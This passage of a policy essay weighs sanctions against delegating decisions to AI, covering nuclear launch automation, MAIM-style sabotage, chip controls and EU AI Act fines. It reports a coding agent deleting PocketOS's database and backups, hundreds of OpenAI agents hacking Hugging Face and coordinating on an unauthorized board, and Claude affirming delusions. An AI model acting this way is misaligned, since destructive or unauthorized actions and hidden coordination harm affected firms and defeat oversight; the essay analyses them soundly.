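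Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision for themselves, since it gives them power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, can order a launch. Dictators are, if anything, less willing than elected leaders to let anyone or anything else make that decision. An elected leader who proposed to hand it over would probably lose office.

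A mistaken launch easily meets all three conditions for self-punishment, because the country that made the mistake could be in ruins within the hour. But much of that ruin would come from the victim's nuclear response. The strongest case for doing without an outside sanction therefore relies on retaliation in kind against the strike, which is itself an outside sanction. Few other decisions a state might delegate carry a comparable threat.

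Even here, some states might gain from automation. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a machine that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", for this purpose, and Johnson describes it as automated. The strategist Thomas Schelling called such a device a "little black box". As Johnson explains, an enemy cannot hope that fear will stop a machine from retaliating, so it has less reason to test the threat. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. For now, Johnson reports, the nuclear powers agree that the danger of an accidental war outweighs any such benefit, and several have pledged to keep people in control.

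Those pledges required little sacrifice. According to AI Frontiers, the American and Chinese presidents easily agreed on human control in 2024 because neither would have considered anything else. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the norm is shallow. Self-interest also gives states more reason to keep humans in control of the final order than of the steps before it. The automated chain that Lin describes would still satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop".

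### Harm that is slow, hidden or shared

A gradual loss of power to AI is much harder to fear than a mistaken launch. Suppose a government gains 5 now by delegating and loses 30 in twenty years. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts as only about 3.6 today, so the government delegates. Its leaders may not count the loss at all if they expect to be out of office by then. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model, which treats each country as a single rational actor. But an American governing party has to think about the next presidential election, which is never more than four years away.

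The delegator may also fail to notice the harm. The best evidence comes from private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgments were not authentically their own, or their actions went against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's true values, so the study mainly measured each conversation's *potential* to disempower. AI models rated the conversations, and in a validation set more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

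Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%. In a typical example of acting against their values, someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

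User ratings bear most directly on self-punishment, and users tended to like delegation unless they could see that it had hurt them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

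These users were consumers asking for advice, though, and a cabinet or a board has rivals, auditors and staff who may notice what its members miss. People who rate conversations are also not typical users, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply. But the findings count against the idea that people will reliably sense when they are giving up too much. Sharma and colleagues link them to Kulveit and colleagues' larger worry that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, work that no longer reflects human values could spread even though people are still nominally involved.

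Escalation at machine speed fails to deter delegation for a different reason. The harm would be quick and obvious, but rivals would share it, and no single government's choice would determine it. A state that automates gets all of the extra speed but bears only part of the added risk of war. If its rival has already automated, holding back removes only some of the danger and leaves the state slower in a crisis. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so a state can see the shared danger clearly and still delegate.

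### What visible failures change

Defenders of the self-punishment view can reply that hidden risks sometimes become visible, and that decision-makers then revise their estimates. There were several examples in 2026. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software serves mainly car rental companies, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes 30 hours of chaos before the company got its data back. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and erased the backups as well. The harm was immediate and obvious, and PocketOS bore much of it, although its customers suffered too. The founder's account spread widely online, so other firms could also learn from the accident.

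A company may learn little about delegation from an outage that millions of customers notice if people dispute what caused it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week in March, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. If that headline was right, Amazon responded to visible harm by giving authority back to people. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. A week later, Fortune (2026) cited a CNBC report that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document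 before the engineers met to discuss it.

In July, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so the damage fell first on a company other than OpenAI. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that some 1,200 shared messages and files on an unauthorized message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in (CyberScoop, 2026). OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

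The incident did set OpenAI back once it became public. The company paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, until later in the year. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. These responses are good evidence that a visible failure can change a developer's behaviour, at least for a while.

OpenAI also introduced measures to stop its agents from carrying out complex cyberattacks on their own. A company that suffers an accident can make delegation safer instead of delegating less. Each successful repair reduces *h* without changing *b*, so a self-interested firm or state then has more reason to delegate.

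## Sanctions between states: sabotage, trade exclusion and denial of chips

If accidents mostly teach states to delegate decisions to AI more safely, someone else has to impose any lasting penalty for delegating. Other governments could do so, alone or together, by damaging the offender's data centers, taxing its exports or refusing to sell it chips. Like retaliation in kind, each sanction deters a state only if it expects to lose more from the sanction than it gains by delegating.

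### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on sabotage. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state racing to build superintelligence would give its rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished.

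The trigger is a bid by one state for AI dominance. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and each generation builds the next. Rivals would then respond in steps:

1. *Espionage.* They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. *Covert sabotage.* Hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected.
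3. *Open cyberattack.* Rivals attack data centers or their power supply and make no secret of it.
4. *Strikes on data centers.* If cyberattacks fail, they use conventional weapons.
5. *Wider hostilities.* They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down, and shows it that the saboteur is prepared to go further.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But MAIM is a threat to strike first rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage avoids the main weakness of retaliation in kind, because the penalty doesn't depend on how much damage copying the breach would do, and the saboteur doesn't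 need advanced AI of its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, though no one has agreed to it. In support, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most AI laboratories is poor, and that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. The proposal would make this more orderly by adding talks about which projects would provoke an attack, inspections, and an understanding that states will not fortify their data centers.

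There is little evidence that this deterrent already works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden, decisive moment in the race. Successful covert sabotage would leave little public trace, so its absence from the record is weaker evidence than it seems, but a threat deters only those who know about it and take it seriously.

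### Objections to MAIM, and a reply

MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to do the unwanted thing, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

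MIRI considers the red line the weakest part. Fully automated research comes very late in the development of superintelligence, which leaves little time to react. AI also speeds up researchers gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The plan is also circular, because states need inspections to know when an attack is justified, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to win them those inspections.

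MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI projects. Developers whose training run fails can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly.

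Delay is not enough to deter a state, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage stops four projects in five, the average return is still 20, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project not worthwhile, or more than 99% if success is worth 1,000. In the earlier nuclear example, a chance of retaliation above 0.5% was enough. Threatening to wreck a project deters much less than threatening to wreck a country, because the state risks losing only what it would have had to give up by complying. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this last point in a critique for RAND, a US research organisation. Adding wider hostilities would increase the penalty, but also the risk of war.

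RAND's more serious charge is that MAIM would be unstable. Mazarr, restating the critique, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that leaders would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Each country would grow more suspicious of the other, in what the RAND critique calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

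Poor information would worsen that suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centers are easier to observe than better algorithms, which may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its US competitors. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think the rival was trying to build superintelligence. Progress could be too fast to detect, or spread across too many laboratories to track. Spies sent to monitor a project could also steal its secrets, so the other side would have reason to treat monitoring as theft.

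Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Frightened states with bad intelligence may attack each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and talks about red lines would make mistakes less likely. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. A red line also doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Even if sabotage didn't stop a project, it could be useful by pushing a rival towards safer methods or forcing it to spend money on protection.

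Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is among the critiques that compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably retaliate or tell who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing, because a state that expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it would never learn who did it.

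The rest of the reply works best as a forecast that states will attack threatening projects out of fear. But fear of one project is a poor basis for enforcing a general rule, because the attacker stops caring about the rule once it is no longer in danger. The power grid example is also weak, because rivals have many other reasons not to attack it. RAND researchers are recommending the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also seek stability through a more resilient AI industry. Governments that take the threat of sabotage seriously have an obvious reason to follow that advice, and each one that does so weakens the threat.

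### Could sabotage deter ordinary delegation?

An army can let AI choose its targets by changing the settings on software it already owns, which no satellite could spot. Even if a rival found out, attacking would rarely be worth the risk. In the earlier game, a rival that responds by delegating too loses 1 in every period, a present value of 20 at a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose that bombing a data center carries a 5% risk of a war in which the rival loses 1,000. The expected loss from bombing is 50, so the rival would rather delegate too. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, but it achieves little against software that the army can reinstall.

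Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend MAIM to stop states from handing decisions to AI. They want states to separate destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody attacks a data center for running consumer services. They also favour careful use of AI in military command. They discuss the danger that people will gradually cede decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, but no single step in that process looks like a bid for dominance, so none would trigger an attack.

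Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion, in which AI research is fully autonomous, from today's AI-assisted research. This is the difference between AI that decides alone and AI that advises, so MAIM's main red line is a norm against handing AI one decision, how to build the next generation of AI. The sanction is sabotage instead of retaliation in kind. Sabotage is unusually well suited to enforcing this norm, because rivals would be afraid enough to act and the project would need enormous data centers. Yet a laboratory could keep a few scientists to approve every experiment its AI proposed, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether those scientists were still making the decisions.

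### Chips can be counted, but judgment cannot

Verification has often been an obstacle to arms control. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

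Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. Data centers and their power supplies are visible, operators could keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed, and cryptography might one day make it possible to prove what chips had been doing without revealing trade secrets. But Daley, citing work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the access needed to reassure one side can expose the other side's weaknesses.

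A norm against delegation is even harder to verify. Computing records can show that a model ran and recommended a target, but not whether the officer who approved it weighed the evidence or clicked "yes" out of habit. The computation is the same in both cases, and so is the record of human approval.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Some of them said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, often checking only that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. If the officers'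 account is accurate, the army had delegated these decisions to Lavender, even though a person formally approved each one. The public learned of the review times because insiders talked to journalists, which is more likely to happen in some countries than in others.

An agreement could require armed forces to log how long each review takes and how often officers reject a recommendation, but these logs might not show whether officers were reviewing cases properly. A government could make officers wait ten minutes before clicking, while an officer who already knew the case well might need only twenty seconds. A high approval rate might only mean that the software was good. To judge a review, inspectors would have to see what information the officer had, which would mean giving a rival some of the army's most sensitive intelligence. A better test would be to slip false targets into the system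 and count how many the officers caught, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment with programmers. An army could run this test on itself, but it is unlikely to let an enemy do so.

### Shutting violators out of trade

States could impose trade penalties without bombing data centers. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a general model for such penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries are tempted to let others pay for cutting carbon emissions because they share the benefits whether or not they contribute. Nordhaus suggested that willing countries form a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

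Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions out. Downs and colleagues likewise found that agreements that require more of their members need more enforcement.

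Countries that buy a lot can gain slightly from a modest tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. This gives the club's members a reason of their own to punish outsiders, much as a wronged state in the earlier game improved its position by retaliating.

A club against delegation could in principle work the same way. Its members would keep people in charge of certain decisions and tax imports from countries that did not. But nobody can estimate how many of a country's officers are really making the decisions, whereas statisticians can estimate its carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. The United States and China, which have the most to gain from delegating, are also the two largest trading nations. Without either of them, the club's threat would be weak, and if both joined, enforcement would depend on each punishing the other. The ozone treaty also restricted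 trade with outsiders, but it covered chemicals that customs officers could identify.

Researchers disagree about how often economic sanctions succeed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or about a third. Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, which lowers the rate to about 4%. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found that the target conceded nothing in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and considered three impossible to judge.

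Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues credited sanctions that contributed to a result, even alongside other pressures. Pape counted a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demands and no other cause explained this better. Pape's standard suits a government deciding whether sanctions can replace force. But if a norm already has some support, sanctions may be worth having even if they only contribute to compliance.

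Both counts also cover only sanctions that were imposed, usually after a threat had failed. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that the most effective threats never lead to sanctions because the target gives way first. The success rate of threats could therefore be higher than either figure. In the 2007 edition of their book, Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked in about half of cases where the goal was modest, and less often where it was ambitious. Persuading a country to restore human review of pension decisions might count as a modest goal, but persuading an army at war to slow down its targeting would be an ambitious one.

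### Denying chips

Refusing to sell advanced chips is the economic measure governments already use most in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to control these chips as they control enriched uranium, to keep them from rogue actors. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule covering chip sales to data centers abroad that serve outside customers. The rule restricts sales to those in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

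Chips are hard to stop at a border. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates, in a figure published in December, that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. US lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The controls are still useful despite smuggling on this scale, since smuggled chips probably cost more and arrive later, but the smuggling makes a country's chips harder to count.

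Even perfect chip controls would be a poor sanction against handing decisions to AI, because a penalty changes behaviour only if the target can avoid it by complying. The United States restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, whether or not Chinese commanders make their own decisions, so China gains no access by keeping people in charge. To turn the controls into a sanction, Washington would have to offer China more chips in return for restraint, and so give up some of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

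Denying a state chips could still limit how much it delegates to AI, since AI systems need chips to run as well as to train. But a government short of chips would probably reserve them for the uses it valued most, including military ones. The decisions that people most want to keep from AI could therefore be among the last affected.

MIRI proposes moving the red line earlier, to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, where monitoring is easier. That would solve much of MAIM's verification problem by stopping advanced AI before anyone built it. It would also delay many of AI's benefits and replace a norm about who decides with the kind of limit on AI capability that Dodge and Hochberg oppose.

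### Who pays to punish?

A state that punishes another usually loses something itself. American chipmakers lose sales when Washington tightens export rules, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over those sales and preparations for a possible Chinese response. A state has even less reason to accept such losses when another country's use of AI to make decisions has not harmed it directly. It would rather let others punish violators and still benefit from the norm.

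The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of 20 players has two traits: boldness, or how much risk of being seen it will accept when breaking a norm, and vengefulness, the chance that it will punish a breach it sees. A player that breaks the norm gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. When a player punishes a breach, the violator loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Players with high scores leave more copies in the next generation, with occasional random changes.

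At first, a little vengefulness is enough to deter breaches. If each of the 19 other players has a 50% chance of seeing a breach and a 10% chance of punishing what it sees, the violator can expect to lose about 8.6 points, nearly three times its gain. But players who never punish save the 2 points they would lose each time they did, and they still benefit from the norm, so they multiply. Once vengefulness has fallen far enough, bold players gain more than they lose by breaking the norm. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. One run ended with a partly established norm, two with hardly any boldness or vengefulness, and two with frequent breaches that almost nobody punished. Axelrod expected the norm to collapse eventually in all of them.

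Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm that people should punish those who fail to punish. A player who ignored a breach still saved 2 points, but now risked losing 9 each time another player noticed. In all five runs, the norm against breaches became established. The result depends on players being vengeful enough at the start. But when José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005, they found that the norm often broke down in much longer runs or when they changed minor assumptions.

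Governments sometimes apply metanorms deliberately, punishing those who fail to punish a violator. The United States has penalized foreign banks for doing business with Iran, and many stopped because they needed access to dollars. This shows that a powerful country can make others join in a punishment they did not choose. The players in Axelrod's model, though, were equals, and any of them could punish any other. If the United States or China broke a norm against delegation, smaller states would struggle to punish it, let alone punish the other great power for tolerating the breach.

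### The nuclear taboo after a nuclear attack

Some scholars of the nuclear taboo think retaliation in kind would be the wrong response even where it is available. At a 2019 workshop on how the United States should respond if North Korea used nuclear weapons, the political theorist Thomas Doyle argued that nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence but would damage the taboo. *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020) summarizes his argument. If North Korea held back after nuclear retaliation, it would do so because it feared another strike. A taboo requires states to hold back because they find nuclear use abhorrent, and retaliating with nuclear weapons would suggest that they do not. Doyle recommended conventional force combined with diplomacy.

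Nina Tannenwald, whose work established the idea of a nuclear taboo, made a similar point in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. She told Common Dreams (2022) that the United States would not answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania reads American and NATO warnings to Russia as threatening a "catastrophic" but non-nuclear response to any use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

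The workshop's participants thought the most likely American response to three of four imagined attacks would be non-nuclear. The exception was an attack with five nuclear weapons on Japan, South Korea and Guam, and even then they thought a conventional invasion authorized by the United Nations would harm the taboo less than a nuclear response would. But Hahn and colleagues warn that participants accepted too readily that breaking a taboo cannot support it. A nuclear response might renew people's horror of nuclear weapons. Nobody has had to test either view, though one participant observed that there is no evidence a norm needs a response in kind to recover.

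Doyle's reasoning is encouraging for a norm against delegation. If a government answers a rival's automated targeting by automating its own, it signals that the practice is normal. It can instead express disapproval through sanctions that don't copy the breach. But governments may not choose the response that would best repair the norm. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*, a separate study with the same title, lists seven aims that the United States would probably have after a nuclear attack. It places restoring the taboo "last, and quite possibly least", after aims such as preventing further attacks, reassuring allies and satisfying voters at home.

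## Sanctions on firms: fines, liability, insurance and lost contracts

The lack of retaliation in kind matters much less for firms than for states, because a government can search a firm's offices, fine it or close it down. This depends on the firm's own government wanting people to keep making the decision. If it doesn't, it can use the same powers against a firm that holds back, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026.

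### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier game between two rivals, delegating left a player 4 better off whatever the other did. Suppose the players are now two firms, and a regulator fines any firm that it catches delegating. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine, delegation does not pay when

*p* × *F* > 4.

The fine must exceed 16 if the chance of detection is 25%, and 80 if it is 5%. Delay raises these figures. If an investigation and the appeals take five years, and the firm's annual discount factor is 0.95, a fine of 16 is worth only about 12.4 today, so the regulator would have to charge nearly 21 at a 25% chance of detection.

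A large enough fine makes not delegating the better choice even against a rival that delegates, so neither firm has to be patient or watch the other. Each firm also gets a payoff of 0 instead of −1. Firms racing to delegate may therefore want the government to threaten them with fines, especially as competition law could stop them from making a private agreement. But when delegation doesn't harm a firm's rivals, the rule only costs the firm money, and it has good reason to lobby against it.

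Regulators can also detect breaches more easily than foreign governments can, because they can demand internal emails, question staff and protect employees who report their employer. Approval records may not show whether a reviewer really decided anything, but a bank regulator could test that by planting flawed loan applications and counting how many the reviewers caught.

### What EU law requires

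The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main human oversight duties to "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit as examples.

Some of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they run. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

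Deployers, the companies and public bodies that use the systems, have other duties. Under *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

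The Act requires that somebody be able to overrule the system, but it doesn't usually require a person to make each decision, so none of this amounts to a general ban on delegation. A lender could let AI refuse applicants automatically while a trained employee watched and occasionally stepped in.

The Act is stricter about a few uses. Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Police who search recorded footage this way may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because the system found a match.

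An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to a norm against delegation. Since 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a lender can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign the loan refusal.

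As of December 2026, the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

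They will not apply to AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Recital 24 of the Act justifies this exclusion partly by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to international law. The Act also excludes national security, although Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. The most detailed oversight rules for AI therefore do not cover the decisions that usually worry supporters of a norm most.

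### Would the fines deter?

Under Chapter XII of the Act, a company that breaches its oversight duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If regulators catch a quarter of breaches, a 3% fine costs an offender 0.75% of turnover on average, so it deters only breaches that would gain the company less than that. For the Act's banned practices, such as social scoring, the maximum is 7%, which at the same detection rate would deter breaches worth up to 1.75% of turnover.

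A bank with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €300 million. With a 25% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be €75 million. That would deter it from dismissing 500 loan reviewers to save €40 million, but not from dismissing 2,000 to save €160 million. If the bank saved €40 million every year and its overall chance of being caught stayed at 25%, its savings would exceed the expected fine by the end of the second year.

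Actual fines may be lower than the maximum. Regulators have to consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and how far the company cooperated. They may also consider what the company gained, which is sensible, but a fine equal to the gain is not enough if many breaches go unpunished. If regulators fine only one breach in four, the company keeps three quarters of its gain on average.

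For small firms, the cap is the *lower* of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A company outside both groups with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, so some medium-sized companies face a proportionally larger maximum fine than the largest companies do. If 25% of violations are detected, a fine of that size deters gains of up to about 1.9% of turnover.

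The EU's AI Act lets member countries use measures besides fines, and a company that has to withdraw an AI system also loses the money the system would have saved it. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a welfare office that leaves pension decisions to AI might pay no fine. It also has no competitors that could take its customers.

### Damages, insurance and licences

Victims can also sue. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so Air Canada remained liable even though it had delegated the task to software.

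Damages usually cover only the victim's loss, which makes them a weak deterrent when few victims sue. In the game, a firm that delegates makes a net gain of 4 and reduces its rival's payoff by 5. If it always had to compensate its rival in full, it would end up 1 worse off. If only one claim in four succeeded, it would pay 1.25 on average and keep 2.75. People who are refused a loan may not know that AI was involved, although the AI Act will require deployers to tell them once the high-risk rules apply.

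The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made claims over AI easier to prove, then abandoned it in 2025. A new EU directive on product liability covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a job application that a machine wrongly rejected.

Insurance can weaken liability, because an insured firm doesn't pay for most of its own mistakes. If the policy excludes AI, the firm bears those costs again. Suppose delegating to AI gains a firm 4 a year but carries a 2% annual chance of a lawsuit costing 300, an average loss of 6 a year. If the firm is insured against the lawsuit at the same premium it would pay without AI, it delegates. Without that cover, it keeps people in charge because the average loss exceeds the gain. A firm with assets of only 100 would still delegate, because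 bankruptcy limits its average loss to 2 a year.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions are so broad that they penalize a firm for taking AI's advice as well as for letting AI decide. To support a norm against delegation, an insurer would have to cover AI only if a qualified person reviewed each decision. The insurer would have a financial reason to check, since it would not have to pay a claim if it could prove that the review was missing.

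Some laws reserve certain roles for humans. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot cast a valid vote on the board. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, and losing it would hurt them far more than a fine would hurt their employer. If a doctor could earn an extra €20,000 by signing whatever the software proposed, but would lose €1 million in future earnings if struck off, any chance of discovery above 2% would deter them.

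These rules control who signs off on a decision more reliably than who makes it. A director can vote as the software recommends. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The invented cases were easy to discover, but if they had been real, probably nobody would have noticed that the lawyers hadn't checked them. As AI makes fewer mistakes, it will be harder to catch professionals who approve its work without checking it.

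### Firms that move and governments that compete

A firm that dislikes a country's rules can threaten to leave. Moving its headquarters would not be enough to escape the AI Act, which binds anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (see INNOQ's annotated *Article 2*). The firm would have to give up its European customers, and few would do that to avoid an expected fine of 0.75% of turnover. Leaving is more realistic when the customers are elsewhere. For instance, a European bank that lends to Brazilians could let AI decide on those loans in São Paulo.

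Governments may also weaken their rules before anyone leaves, to attract or keep investment. The EU's postponement looks like an example. Its supporters spoke of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The postponement was also one of ten packages for simplifying EU law since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

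The delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to tell them how to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. The amendment softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so that companies now only have to support their learning, but it kept the duty to put competent people in charge of oversight. So far, competition between governments seems to have delayed the European norm without removing it. If the EU postpones the rules again after the standards are ready, the practical explanation will be harder to believe.

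### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

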